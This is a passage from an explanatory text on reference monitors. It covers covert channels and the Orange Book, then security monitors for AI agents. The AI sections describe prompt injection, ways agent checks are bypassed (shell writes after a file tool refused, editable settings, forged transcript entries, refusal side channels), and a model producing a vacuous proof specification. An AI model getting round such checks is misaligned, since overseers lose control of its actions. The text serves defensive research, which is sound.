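LOCK's trusted computing base had 115,887 lines of code, though fewer than 1,000 of them ran in the processor's kernel mode. Writing the trusted software took 64,448 hours. The formal specifications and proofs added 58 percent to that, or 37,581 hours (about 20 person-years). The extra work for high assurance added 26 percent to the whole software effort. LOCK ran at about 97 percent of the speed of ordinary Unix on similar hardware, so speed was less of a problem than it had been for KSOS.

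The formal work found 68 percent of the security flaws detected in LOCK's most critical mechanisms. The developers then turned LOCK into a product, the Standard Mail Guard, and recorded flaws of every kind, of which only 14 percent were of a type that formal methods could detect. The formal assurance team found 19 percent of all the recorded flaws, so it must have found some by other means, perhaps by reading closely. Smith concluded that the value of formal methods depends on how many of a system's essential properties the formal model includes.

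### No market, or no demand from the government?

By Smith's count, only three products completed an A1 evaluation: SCOMP, Gemini's GEMSOS and Boeing's MLS LAN. None found a market beyond a small group of defence customers. One explanation is that hardly anyone wanted such systems, because they were expensive and most did not run familiar software. Their builders also had trouble keeping up with the market. The LOCK team designed a system for text terminals just as customers were moving to networked workstations, and added internet networking only in 1992, using its company's own money.

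The other explanation is that the government asked manufacturers for high assurance and then bought systems with lower assurance. A 1987 federal policy known as "C2 by '92" set class C2 as the general target for multi-user systems, and C2 doesn't enforce security levels. Smith notes that most companies selling systems with security levels went only as far as B1, although the Defense Department's guidance did not recommend B1 for data at several levels. In a 2001 lecture, Roger Schell, who had commissioned Anderson's study, argued that the technology for verifiable protection existed but the security community lacked the will to use it.

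For defence sales, the record supports Schell's side of the argument. The government was the main customer for security levels, wrote the guidance, and controlled exports. If it had refused to buy B1 systems for work that needed a higher rating under its own guidance, Digital would have had a stronger reason to finish its kernel. There is much less evidence that banks or manufacturers would have paid for A1 under any purchasing policy, since few of them had a use for military classifications.

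### The Common Criteria and evaluation today

The Common Criteria, written jointly by several North American and European governments, became an international standard in 1999 and replaced the Orange Book soon afterwards. Each Orange Book class required a fixed set of features. Under the Common Criteria, a document called the security target lists what a product is supposed to do, and an evaluation assurance level from EAL1 to EAL7 indicates how thoroughly evaluators checked it. A product can receive a high level for a very modest list of functions, so a buyer has to read the security target to know what the evaluators checked.

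Much of the older approach remains in the Common Criteria. From EAL2 upwards, developers must explain how the security functions protect themselves from tampering and why nobody can bypass them, which covers Anderson's first two requirements. EAL6 brings back the third by requiring the code that enforces security to have minimal complexity. It also requires a formal model of the policy, and EAL7 adds a formal presentation of the design.

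Few operating systems have gone that far. In 2008, the separation kernel INTEGRITY-178B reached EAL6 with some additional requirements, under a standard set of requirements the US government had written for such kernels. The US scheme withdrew that set in 2011 and now evaluates each type of product, such as firewalls or mobile phones, against a standard profile. These profiles mostly call for specific features and tests, and a manufacturer gets little credit for a proof.

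Elsewhere, the upper levels are still used mainly for smart cards and security chips, which are small enough to examine closely. The international agreement on recognising certificates generally covers only shared profiles and the lowest two levels. The European Union's scheme, which has applied since February 2025, also uses the Common Criteria and offers two grades, "substantial" and "high".

American defence buyers are showing signs of renewed interest. In 2025, the Pentagon's acquisition office assessed the purchase of a product whose developers had used formal methods, and found benefits for cost, quality and schedule. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has moved formal methods into more than 20 acquisition programmes and is running further pilot projects until 2028. A single assessment cannot show that the benefits are general, but buyers in the 1980s had no such evidence. AI systems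 have also made proofs much cheaper since then.

### The confinement problem

Even a monitor that deserved the highest rating would let some secrets out, as Butler Lampson explained in a 1973 paper. A customer gives confidential data to a program someone else wrote and wants to be sure the program will not pass the data on. Lampson called this the confinement problem.

The program might save the data in a file or send it to its author, and a monitor can block both. It might also hide the data in something it is supposed to send, such as the last few digits of the customer's bill. Or it might alternate between heavy computing and idling, so that an accomplice on the same machine could read the data from changes in the speed of his own program. Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel because nobody intended it to carry information.

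The monitor works correctly in such a case, because it compares each access with the policy and both programs make only permitted accesses. The Orange Book distinguished storage channels, in which one program changes something that another can read, from timing channels, in which one program changes how long another has to wait.

One way to search for both is the shared resource matrix, which Richard Kemmerer published in 1983. The analyst lists everything that programs at different levels share, then works out who can change it and who can notice. Suppose Sarah, working at Secret, unknowingly runs a Trojan horse that Umar wrote, while Umar runs a second program at Unclassified:

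| Shared item | Can Sarah's program change it? | Can Umar's program notice? | Possible channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of *plan* | Yes | No, the monitor refuses | None |
| Contents of *menu* | No, the monitor refuses | Yes | None |
| Free space on the disk | Yes, by creating files | Yes, when the disk is full | Storage |
| Processor time | Yes, by computing for longer | Yes, if it has a clock | Timing |

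The monitor guards the first two items because the policy treats them as objects. The other two are side effects of sharing a machine. A guide in the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*, the series that included the Orange Book, lists many less obvious cases, including competition for a device controller and for the system's table of active memory segments. The analysis finds a channel only if the analyst thought to list the shared item.

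### How fast a channel can leak

Suppose the two programs use processor time. They divide time into slots of 10 milliseconds. To send a 1, Sarah's program computes throughout the slot, and to send a 0 it stays idle. Umar's program measures how much work it gets done in each slot. If it reads every slot correctly, it receives

> 1 bit ÷ 0.01 seconds = 100 bits per second

Other users' programs also take up processor time, so Umar will misread some slots. If each bit has a probability *p* of arriving wrong, independently of the others, the most information the channel can carry is

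> *C* = (1 − *H*(*p*)) ÷ *T*, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Here *T* is the length of a slot in seconds, and *H* measures how much uncertainty the errors create. If one bit in ten is wrong, *H* is 0.47 and the capacity falls to 53 bits per second. Umar can still get the message through by repeating or encoding it. The capacity reaches zero only if half the bits are wrong, because the received bits are then no better than guesses.

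The Orange Book called any channel faster than 100 bits per second "high", since many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It considered less than 1 bit per second acceptable for most purposes, and asked designers to make it possible, where they could, to audit the use of channels that might exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds. What these rates mean depends on the secret:

| Rate | A page of 3,000 characters | A 256-bit encryption key |
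|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 4 minutes | 2.6 seconds |
| 1 bit per second | 6 hours 40 minutes | 4 minutes 16 seconds |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | 67 hours | 43 minutes |

Limiting a channel to 1 bit per second helps protect a large archive, but does very little to protect a key that unlocks the archive. Faster hardware has also made the old limits harder to meet. In 2016, Daniel Gruss and colleagues sent data between two programs through a processor's cache at 496 kilobytes per second, about 40,000 times the rate the Orange Book called high. Spectre attacks commonly use a cache channel of this kind.

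### Fuzzy time and other countermeasures

A designer can close some channels by no longer sharing the resource. If Sarah and Umar each have a fixed part of the disk, neither can tell how full the other's part is. Giving each of them fixed slots of processor time closes the channel in the example, but when Sarah has nothing to run, her slots go unused. The developers of a security kernel for IBM's System/370 found that they could not remove every channel without an unacceptable loss of performance, and settled for reducing them to "acceptable bandwidths".

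Digital's team faced a timing channel in the hardware itself. In a VAX with several processors, all reached memory over the same bus, so a program on one processor could slow down a program on another. The team could not redesign the hardware, so Wei-Ming Hu targeted the accurate clock that every timing channel needs. His method, "fuzzy time", made all the clocks available to a virtual machine irregular. The kernel delivered timer interrupts at random intervals. It also blurred the timing of input and output, since a program could otherwise have used a disk as a clock.

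As a simplified example, suppose Sarah's program can slow Umar's by 10 percent, and Umar's program counts how many times it runs a loop between two clock ticks. If the ticks come exactly every 10 milliseconds, a 10 percent drop in the count is obvious, and each tick carries one bit.

If the ticks instead come at random intervals between 1 and 19 milliseconds, still averaging 10, the counts vary by about 52 percent from one tick to the next, too much for a single count to reveal a 10 percent drop. Umar can average over *n* ticks, which reduces the variation to 52/√*n* percent. He needs 400 ticks, or 4 seconds for each bit, to bring it down to 2.6 percent, which is small enough to detect the drop fairly reliably. The channel's rate falls from 100 bits per second to 0.25. Clever encoding would recover some of the loss, but far from all of it.

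The main attraction of fuzzy time is that it also slows timing channels the analysts have failed to find. But it deprives legitimate programs of accurate clocks too, and it has no effect on storage channels. An attacker can still extract a 256-bit key in about 17 minutes at 0.25 bits per second.

Digital's team used the scheduler to limit leaks through the cache. Emptying the cache at every switch between programs stops one program from timing what another has left there, but slows the machine. The team's "lattice scheduler" chose what to run next partly by security level. If programs run in order from Unclassified up to Top Secret, any information leaked through the cache flows upwards, which the policy allows. The kernel then has to empty the cache only when it returns to a lower level. With four levels, that means once per round instead of four times.

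All of these measures depend on the evaluator knowing which resources the hardware shares, but manufacturers do not document all of those resources. This is one reason seL4's confidentiality theorem still leaves out timing.

### Users who misuse their rights

Most spies inside an organisation don't need a covert channel. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow over more than 20 years, searched the bureau's case files for his own name and address to see whether anyone suspected him. He was entitled to use the system, so a perfect monitor enforcing the same permissions would have let him search. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents from military networks that she was cleared to use.

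The two cases call for different remedies. "No analyst may copy more than 200 documents a day" is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it by keeping a count. Such a limit might have stopped Manning, or at least slowed her down considerably. It would not have stopped Hanssen, whose searches were few and looked like ordinary work. Only someone who knew what he was working on could have judged that he had no good reason to make them.

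For this reason, the Orange Book required audit records as well as access checks. From class B3 upwards, the system also had to watch for a build-up of suspicious events and alert an administrator immediately. Audit can deter people who expect to be caught, and it helps investigators afterwards. But audit works only if somebody reads the records, and the secret may already have leaked by then.

### Policies that are wrong

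A correct monitor will also enforce a bad policy. David Clark and David Wilson argued in 1987 that the Orange Book's rules about levels did not address the fraud and error that most businesses feared. A company wants to prevent one clerk from both ordering goods and approving the payment. If the order and payment records have the same level, the Bell–LaPadula rules allow one person to alter both. The access matrix could give the two rights to different people, but the model does not require this.

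Clark and Wilson proposed different rules, under which users change important data only through approved programs that keep the accounts consistent, and no one person can carry out every step of a sensitive transaction. A monitor can enforce these rules too, but only if someone has written them down. A payment system could pass an evaluation against Bell–LaPadula and still let a clerk pay invoices to himself.

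The Orange Book's evaluators checked whether the product enforced its policy, and left each organisation to decide who should have which clearance and access to which files. Organisations often grant too much access, because people complain when they can't open a file they need but rarely when they can open too many. One check is to take the few files whose loss would do the most damage, list everyone who can read or change each one, either directly or by changing its permissions, and show each list to the person responsible for that file.

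## Placing a reference monitor around an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with software called a harness. The model reads a task and proposes an action to the harness, such as running a command or sending a message, in a structured request called a tool call. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.

In Anderson's terms, the agent is the subject, the objects are the files, mailboxes, websites and programs it can reach, and each tool call is a reference to one or more of those objects. The access matrix needs a separate row for the agent because the person it works for may want to give it fewer rights than their own.

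The monitor must treat the agent as an untrusted subject even if its owner and developer are both honest, because a model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In an attack known as prompt injection, someone puts instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read, and the model may follow them. The attacker can then choose actions that run with the owner's rights, roughly as Umar could when Sarah ran his calendar program.

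### What agents took over from operating systems

An agent manages files, starts programs, fetches data from the network and saves its state, much as an operating system does. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this resemblance to find which protections agents lack. They listed 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in agents' documentation and source code, and in the research literature.

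| Result | Mechanisms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carried over intact | 11 | Reading files |
| Present, but the protection depends on the model or on a check that another route avoids | 26 | A path check in one tool |
| Present, but works differently | 14 | Resuming a session restores its text, not its full state |
| Missing | 65 | A memory limit for each task |

Most of the missing mechanisms are protections, such as separate privilege levels, quotas and tamper-proof audit logs. Only four of the 11 intact mechanisms are protections, and all four are at the boundary between the agent and its host computer. Inside that boundary, the user's request, a stranger's web page and the output of a tool all reach the same model, and whatever the model proposes runs with the user's full authority.

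The count overstates the danger in one respect, because an agent runs on an ordinary operating system and an administrator can limit its memory from outside even if the agent has no such limit. The evidence varies in strength. For 84 of the mechanisms, the researchers relied on their own analysis of documents and designs. They tested 25 by experiment and had to change two verdicts, both from "missing" to partly present.

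### Three coding agents against three requirements

The experiments used Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which developers run on their own machines. Each run used a fresh container with no route to the internet, and all three agents used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol. In some runs a script replaced the model and issued the tool calls, to show what the harness would block regardless of the model's decisions. In other runs the model made the decisions, and the researchers repeated each of these tests five times. They also varied the permission mode, from the default to a "bypass" mode that turns off requests for approval.

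The agents failed the requirement that the monitor always be invoked, because their checks sat in individual tools. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project's directory, even in bypass mode, but a shell command could write there. In all five runs with a real model, the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. Nobody had injected an instruction to get around the check.

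Network access had the same gap. The built-in web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the destination, but a shell command reached an internal host under all three agents. With a real model, Codex CLI's agent contacted the host in all five runs and Gemini CLI's did so in one. Claude Code's agent never tried, so its runs reflect the model's choices in that setting and did not test the harness.

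In all 45 runs, a sub-agent, which an agent starts to do part of its work, could write outside the project exactly when its parent could, so delegating a risky job did not reduce the rights that went with it. Claude Code's command for stopping a task reported success and removed the task from its list, but left the process running. Schneider's monitors need a working stop command because they enforce a policy by stopping the program.

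The tampering results resemble those of Karger and Schell on Multics. In bypass mode, all three agents could edit their own settings files, and Gemini CLI could also do so in its file-editing mode. Li and colleagues showed only that the files were writable, not that the agents would adopt the new settings. Claude Code and Codex CLI could also rewrite the transcripts of their own actions. When the researchers added a forged entry in the right format and resumed the session, each of the three agents loaded it as a message from the user in all eight of its runs. All three also accepted a false time from a tool in every run, so a rule such as "no changes before Monday" needs a clock outside the agent's control.

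Claude Code and Codex CLI can use a second model to decide whether to approve risky actions. In tests of five kinds of failure, including empty replies and dropped connections, both of these model-based monitors correctly blocked the action every time, after one to three minutes of retries. But both read the text of the proposed action, which the agent writes. Codex CLI's monitor also reads the agent's justification and stores its verdict in a file that the agent can change. The tests did not include text written to make either monitor approve a harmful action.

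The third requirement is the hardest to judge. Li and colleagues found that rules written into the model's instructions meet none of Anderson's requirements. The model may ignore them, injected text can override them, and nobody can verify in advance how a neural network will apply them. Controls outside the model did better, and a sandbox on the host computer met all three requirements. But Li and colleagues judged the third by whether someone can check the policy in advance, which is easier than checking the whole mechanism.

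A sandbox built from Linux containers depends on the entire Linux kernel, which nobody has analysed completely. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) cites Copy Fail, a kernel flaw that could let a program gain administrator rights. The flaw had existed for nearly a decade when researchers disclosed it in April 2026.

### A proof that holds for any model

Moon and Varshney prove something about the layer between the model and the world and leave the model itself out of the proof. They applied the method to PocketFlow, an agent framework of about 100 lines, using Dafny:

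1. They define a type called Action, which contains every request the model can make. PocketFlow's interface has four kinds of action.
2. They declare the model as a procedure with no body that returns an Action. Dafny knows nothing else about it, so any proof has to work for every value it could return.
3. They write a policy for the effects the layer may produce. It may read files only under a chosen workspace directory, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. If it rejects an action, the result is an event with no outside effect.
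4. They prove by induction that an abstract version of the layer always keeps to this policy.
5. They give a refinement proof that every step of a more detailed version matches a permitted step of the abstract one.

Suppose the workspace is /work and the model asks to read /home/sarah/plan. The layer finds that the path does not start with /work and reads nothing, so the list of files read so far still satisfies the policy. If the model asks for /work/notes, the layer reads the file and adds its path to the list, which still satisfies the policy. The argument is the same whether the model is honest, hijacked or much more capable than today's models.

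A proof covering three invariants and four kinds of action has only about a dozen main cases. Dafny checked each route through the example agents in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. AI models wrote the specifications and proofs, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (short pieces of text) per run.

The result assumes that the agent has no other route to the outside world. The theorem does not cover a direct call to a Python library, a second network connection or a bug in the kernel. It also does not cover a mistake in the assumed link between the detailed model and the Python program that runs, because the proof stops at the model. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) reaches a similar position with a different formal system. It proves in Lean that a monitor keeps an agent within its contract however the agent behaves, but that the guarantee no longer holds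 if a tool bypasses the monitor.

One example is an agent that tests a company's websites and may send only read-type requests, and only to the company's own addresses. If a page redirects the agent to another company's address, the monitor blocks the agent's request to that address. To enforce the rule on request types, the monitor must inspect each request before it is encrypted. A check in the kernel could read only the destination, because the request type is encrypted by then.

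The guarantee is also weaker when the listed actions are broad. If one action is "run this shell command", the theorem shows little more than that the agent ran permitted shell commands. Even a narrow policy needs careful reading. The PocketFlow theorem guarantees that every path read starts with the workspace's path. If the workspace is /work, the path /work/../home/sarah/plan meets that condition but leads out of the workspace, so other code has to simplify paths before the check.

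One of Moon and Varshney's own specifications led to a useless proof. Their second example was an agent that looks up documents and may open only those on a list. The standard specification template had a field for tool calls but none for documents. In one version of the experiment, the AI model that wrote the specification could see the program's code. It detected the mismatch and left the list of tool calls empty. Dafny then proved that every tool call on the list was approved, which was true because there were none. The proof did not restrict which documents the agent could open.

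This specification had passed three automatic quality checks, two of which used deliberately weakened or faulty proofs. When the model could not see the code, it instead treated opening a document as a kind of tool call, and the theorem was not vacuous. Moon and Varshney suggest testing that each list in a safety rule can contain something. For any proof, an evaluator can likewise ask in which runs the rule has anything to check.

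### Two permitted actions that are forbidden in sequence

Suppose Sarah's agent handles her email. It may read the file customers.csv, because she often asks about customers, and it may send email, but it must not send customer data outside the company. An access matrix that grants "read" on the file and "send" on the mail tool permits both actions but cannot express this restriction on combining them.

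Schneider's two-state monitor could enforce a simple version by blocking all outside email once the agent has read the file. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe FORGE, a monitor that also tracks which events may have influenced which. Its policies are in Datalog, a language of if-then rules from database research. The symbol ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and":

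```
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), HasSecret(f).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The first rule marks an event that brings in sensitive data. The second passes the mark to anything that depends on a marked event, through any number of steps. The third blocks a marked message to an outsider. Here is a run with an injected instruction:

1. Sarah asks the agent to answer an email from a supplier.
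2. The agent opens the email, which contains a hidden instruction to include the customer list in the reply.
3. The agent reads customers.csv. The policy allows this, and the monitor records SensitiveInput(3).
4. The agent tries to email the supplier. The file's contents were in the text the model read when it wrote the message, so the monitor records DependsOn(4, 3).

The first rule gives HasSecret(3), the second gives HasSecret(4), and the third gives Deny(4), so the monitor blocks the email. The monitor would have allowed the agent to answer the supplier without opening the file, or to answer first and open the file afterwards. It would also have allowed an email to a colleague inside the company.

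The rule is also crude because it treats each output as depending on everything the model has read in that conversation. FORGE has to assume this because it has no access to the model's internals. After step 3, it would block even a message to the supplier that said only "See you on Tuesday". The researchers' own version of the rule adds a third condition, that the message depends on untrusted text. That would let the agent send a customer's record to an outside accountant at Sarah's request, provided no stranger's text was in the conversation. But it would no longer stop the agent from sending the customer list to the wrong address by mistake.

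In a small test of such a rule, an injected instruction told an agent to send top-secret merger plans to an attacker. With only a written warning against leaking data, the agent sent them in all five trials. With FORGE, the agent never succeeded in sending them, and it still completed all five harmless tasks. A Bell–LaPadula policy on the same monitor did equally well. The guarantee behind these results holds only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and its record of events and dependencies is accurate.

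### Shell commands that hide their effects

A rule about outside messages works only if the monitor can identify the actions that send them. Coding agents do much of their work through a general shell, where a command like "python report.py" might print a table or upload the customer list. The text of the command doesn't show which, and if the monitor lets it run to find out, the list may already have been sent.

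*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives each command a trial run. The monitor runs the command on a temporary layer over the file system, records its system calls and holds its network requests at a proxy. It translates what it observes into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and checks these against the policy. If the policy permits these actions, the monitor makes the file changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

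The monitor also keeps a label for each file. Suppose the agent uploads report.txt to an outside site, copies customers.csv over report.txt, and then uploads report.txt again. Tether allows the first upload and the copy, but the copy changes the label of report.txt to "Sensitive". Tether then blocks the second upload, although the command is identical to the first. A policy language like Cedar could not distinguish the two uploads if it evaluated each request without those labels.

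The policy language is built into Lean, so the same definition runs as the monitor and is used in the proofs. The researchers proved seven invariants for the 24-rule policy in their tests, covering permitted sequences of any length. One is that data labelled "Secret" never reaches an outside host.

These proofs are about abstract actions. The translation from system calls to these actions is unproved, so the team tested it with randomly generated workflows and with an AI agent told to break through. The agent's success rate fell from 40 percent to zero over three versions as the researchers fixed the flaws it found, including a failure to track hard links, which give one file several names. Some channels, such as io_uring, bypass the system calls that Tether traces, so Tether blocks them entirely.

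When the monitor can't determine what a program did with a file, it assumes the most harmful possibility. An agent that searches the whole disk for a word will open secret files along the way, and Tether then treats the agent as having read them. This caused 17 of Tether's 74 false alarms. Another 50 came from agents editing protected system files without being asked to, and in those cases it seems reasonable to refuse the edit or ask the user.

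### Comparing CaMeL, FORGE and Tether

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, changes the agent itself. One model, which never receives untrusted text, turns the user's request into a program. A second model reads the untrusted text but cannot affect which steps the program takes. An interpreter runs the program and checks where data came from before it allows an action.

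*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks in which some of the text contains injected instructions. Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on AgentDojo, but with a different model and a different attack. Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents.

| | CaMeL | FORGE | Tether |
|---|---|---|---|
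| Policy language | Information-flow rules checked by an interpreter | Datalog | A language built into Lean |
| What is guaranteed or proved | By design, untrusted text cannot change the program | By construction, a denied action never runs, if the monitor's two conditions hold | Seven invariants of the test policy, proved in Lean for abstract actions |
| Successful attacks | 0.2%, against 47.0% without it | 1.7%, against 25.2% without it | None of 344 |
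| Effect on useful work | Completed 38.0% of harmless tasks, against 82.7% | Completed 57.3% of harmless tasks, against 79.0% | Blocked something in 4.7% of harmless runs |

Tether's figures look best but measure something narrower. The 344 attacks are only those in which the monitor could trace and model every action, which leaves out background processes and databases. Replaying a recorded run also cannot show whether an agent would have finished its task after a refusal. The researchers refined their policy on traces from the benchmarks, so a company using it on new work should expect more false alarms. On the same runs, Claude Code's model-based monitor with its default rules caught 91.6 percent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 9.7 percent of the harmless runs.

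In FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues ran two policies on the same monitor with the same model. The first followed an earlier information-flow design called FIDES and blocked any consequential action once untrusted text had entered the conversation. The second checked whether the user had requested the action and where its target came from. Attacks succeeded about equally often, at 1.5 and 1.7 percent, but the agent completed 32.2 percent of harmless tasks under the first policy and 57.3 percent under the second. Much of the drop in task completion that people attribute to monitors may therefore come from overly broad policies.

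A monitor can help an agent do its job. In simulated airline customer service, FORGE raised the share of successful attempts from 74.7 to 81.5 percent. It blocked actions that broke the airline's rules and sent the agent the reason, so the agent could correct itself. Most checks took less than a millisecond.

### What a refusal gives away

An explanation that helps an honest agent can also inform an attacker. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) gives the example of an agent that follows an injected instruction to read /etc/shadow, where Linux stores scrambled passwords. The monitor returns "permission denied". It would have returned "file not found" if the file didn't exist, so the denial reveals that the file exists, and the agent can email that fact to the attacker. A rule like HasSecret would let the email through because it contains no protected data and doesn't depend on a successful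 read.

One such answer reveals very little, but an agent can ask many times. If a company keeps a file named after each customer, an agent that isn't allowed to open any of them could try a thousand names and learn which are customers.

Chinaei's remedy records each refusal as an event and marks the agent's next tool call as possibly influenced by it, so the monitor can follow the mark as it would follow secret data. In tests, the monitor blocked all three attack scenarios, while a simpler tracker missed them all. Three scenarios are too few to show how much harmless work the method would block, which matters because agents often have good reason to try something else after a refusal. Marking only the next call might also miss an attacker who has the agent do something unrelated first.

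A simpler defence is to make refusals uninformative. The MIT group's redesign of Multics gave the same answer for a forbidden file and a nonexistent one. But an agent can't correct a mistake without an explanation. In 15 trials with a group of medical agents, FORGE refused access to a drug database 40 times. After receiving its feedback, the agents obtained the necessary approval, tried again, and reached the right answer in every trial. A builder could explain refusals where the rule and the object are public knowledge, and use the uniform answer where the object's existence is sensitive.

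Outsiders may also learn from refusals they never see. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) considers an agent that may send only the exact reply its user has approved. An injected instruction makes the agent try to send a private value just before that reply. If the value differs from the approved reply, the monitor refuses to send it and the reply goes out on schedule. If the two match, the monitor allows the message, so the approved text goes out one step early. Someone who can time the messages learns whether the private value matched, even though every message contained only approved text.

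### Authorised is not the same as intended

Some harmful actions break no rule that a monitor could reasonably enforce. An agent with permission to edit a program can add a subtle flaw to it, and the file operation looks the same as it would for an honest edit. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2 and 22.1 percent of the runs in their two benchmarks required a person or another model to understand the content.

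In other cases the monitor could distinguish an attack from ordinary work if it waited. Suppose Sarah's agent finds a web guide with instructions to add a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of her project's code. Many legitimate guides recommend such scripts. If the monitor has to allow or deny the change immediately, it will either obstruct ordinary work or let in an attack.

Kairos, the monitor that Hempel and colleagues built, has a third option. It can hold an effect while the agent continues:

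1. The policy can't trace the script to a trusted source, so the monitor stores it in a temporary layer that only the agent sees.
2. The agent carries on and saves a new version of the code, which runs the script inside the agent's virtual machine.
3. The script tries to send Sarah's private key to an outside address, and the policy refuses.
4. A judge, which can be a person or a language model, reviews the record and discards the script. Sarah's real project never contained it.

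Kairos is thus a kind of edit automaton. It can hold a file change or a request that needs no real answer, but if the agent needs a web page's contents to continue, the judge must decide before the request goes out.

Hempel and colleagues separate what they guarantee from what they measure. They guarantee confinement, meaning that no effect leaves the virtual machine until the monitor releases it, and a refused effect never becomes visible outside. This holds even for a fully hostile agent, as long as all channels are monitored, the monitor and host work correctly, and the company that runs the model does not help the attacker. The guarantee also covers harm from causes other than injection. They mention recent incidents in which agents compromised systems far outside their tasks, including one in July 2026 that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

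The researchers could only measure, not prove, whether the monitor releases the right effects. On AgentDojo, Kairos cut the attack success rate from 47.0 to 2.7 percent, and the agent completed 85.1 percent of harmless tasks, about as many as without any defence. When the monitor refused every effect the policy could not approve, instead of holding it for a judge, attacks succeeded about as often but the agent completed only 42.7 percent of the tasks.

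Kairos did less well when later steps depended on held effects. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks under attack, the agent completed 37.1 percent of tasks with Kairos and 55.5 percent without a defence. When an attacker rewrote the injections after each failure, 8.8 percent of attacks succeeded. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the judge mistook the document's instructions for the user's.

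All these tests used simulated tools with names and labelled arguments. At its real boundary, Kairos monitors only file operations and network requests, which reveal less about what an agent is trying to do. It also detects sensitive data by matching text, so an agent could hide a key's origin by encoding the key before sending it.

To define which disclosures an injection adds, Dongol compares the real agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if the imaginary one could be made to reveal everything the real one reveals. This definition doesn't need a separate list of permitted disclosures for each task. Suppose Sarah has told her agent to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injected instruction that makes it send the calendar reveals nothing new, because the attacker could have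 asked for a meeting. It would be a leak if the instruction also made the agent send a password reset code.

He proved in Isabelle that one rule gives this kind of security for any plan. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor must permanently withdraw every tool that an injected instruction could use. Withdrawing them even one step later leaves time for an injected call. The theorem covers injections that each make a single call, and attackers who see messages but not their timing.

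Under this rule, an agent can't answer an email, because it can't send anything after reading one. The monitor could instead let the user approve what the agent sends, but Sarah has to approve the exact message. If she only approves one use of the mail tool, an injected call can use up her approval to send private data, and the monitor will then refuse her own reply. Dongol's definition also requires a plan that exists before the agent reads anything untrusted. If the model chooses each call as it goes, there is no such plan, and so no imaginary agent to compare the real one with.

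## Using an AI model as the monitor

Fixed rules can limit which files an agent reads and where it sends messages, but they can't distinguish a good edit from sabotage. Suppose Sarah asks her agent to fix the date format on an invoice page. The agent proposes a change that also copies customers' card numbers into a log file it is allowed to write. No rule about files forbids this. A model-based monitor could compare the change with Sarah's request and detect that she never asked for card numbers to be copied.

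The main argument for using a model is that it can judge meaning and intent. In Sistla and colleagues' tests, about a quarter of the recorded agent runs needed this kind of judgement. A model can also apply a general instruction, such as "don't disclose customers' private details", to cases that nobody listed in advance. It may allow harmless actions that a cruder rule would block, as the judge in Kairos did.

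*Aligning the model was never going to govern it*, an opinion article in The Next Web, argues that a frontier model meets none of Anderson's three requirements. It says a model fails the second, that the monitor always be invoked, because a model with tools is a confused deputy. That objection applies to a model expected to police its own actions. A separate monitor needs no tools, and ordinary code can send it every tool call and run the call only if the monitor approves. An evaluator can examine that code like any other. The other two requirements are much harder to meet.

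### No exact definition of harm

Proving a monitor correct requires an exact statement of what it should do. The toy monitor's policy took three lines, but nobody has written a comparable definition of "harmful". The same text stating a medicine's fatal dose can be useful to a nurse and dangerous in the hands of a poisoner. Pérez-Acle (2026) avoids the problem in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* by forbidding one specified operation, and acknowledges that this is not a model of harm.

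Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, draws the much stronger conclusion that perfect safety through machine learning is "logically impossible". He argues that people use machine learning because they can't list all the rules, so they also can't supply examples that cover all the rules. The premise is a fair account of why someone would want a model-based monitor, but a learner can sometimes generalise correctly from incomplete examples. Without a definition of what is harmful, a builder can't prove that the monitor blocks everything harmful and nothing else, but can still prove something narrower.

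Researchers who verify neural networks usually prove narrower properties, for example that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of this type for two text filters. One recognises users who ask a chatbot whether it is human, and the other deals with medical questions.

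The benchmark takes a sentence and a set of generated variants with the same meaning. A language model turns each variant into 30 numbers, which define a point in 30-dimensional space. A verifier then has to prove that the filter gives the right answer for every point in the smallest box that contains these points.

Such a proof covers all the generated variants and any other sentence that falls inside the box, but not a paraphrase that falls outside it. The proof also relies on an unverified network, much larger than the filter, to convert the words to numbers.

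### Proofs about networks

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

Suppose a network has one input *x* between −1 and 1 and two units, *a* = ReLU(*x*) and *b* = ReLU(−*x*). Its output is *a* + *b*, and someone wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1. A quick method finds the largest value of each unit separately. Both *a* and *b* can reach 1, so this shows only that the output is at most 2. The verifier therefore splits the problem:

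- If *x* ≥ 0, then *b* = 0 and the output is *x*, which is at most 1.
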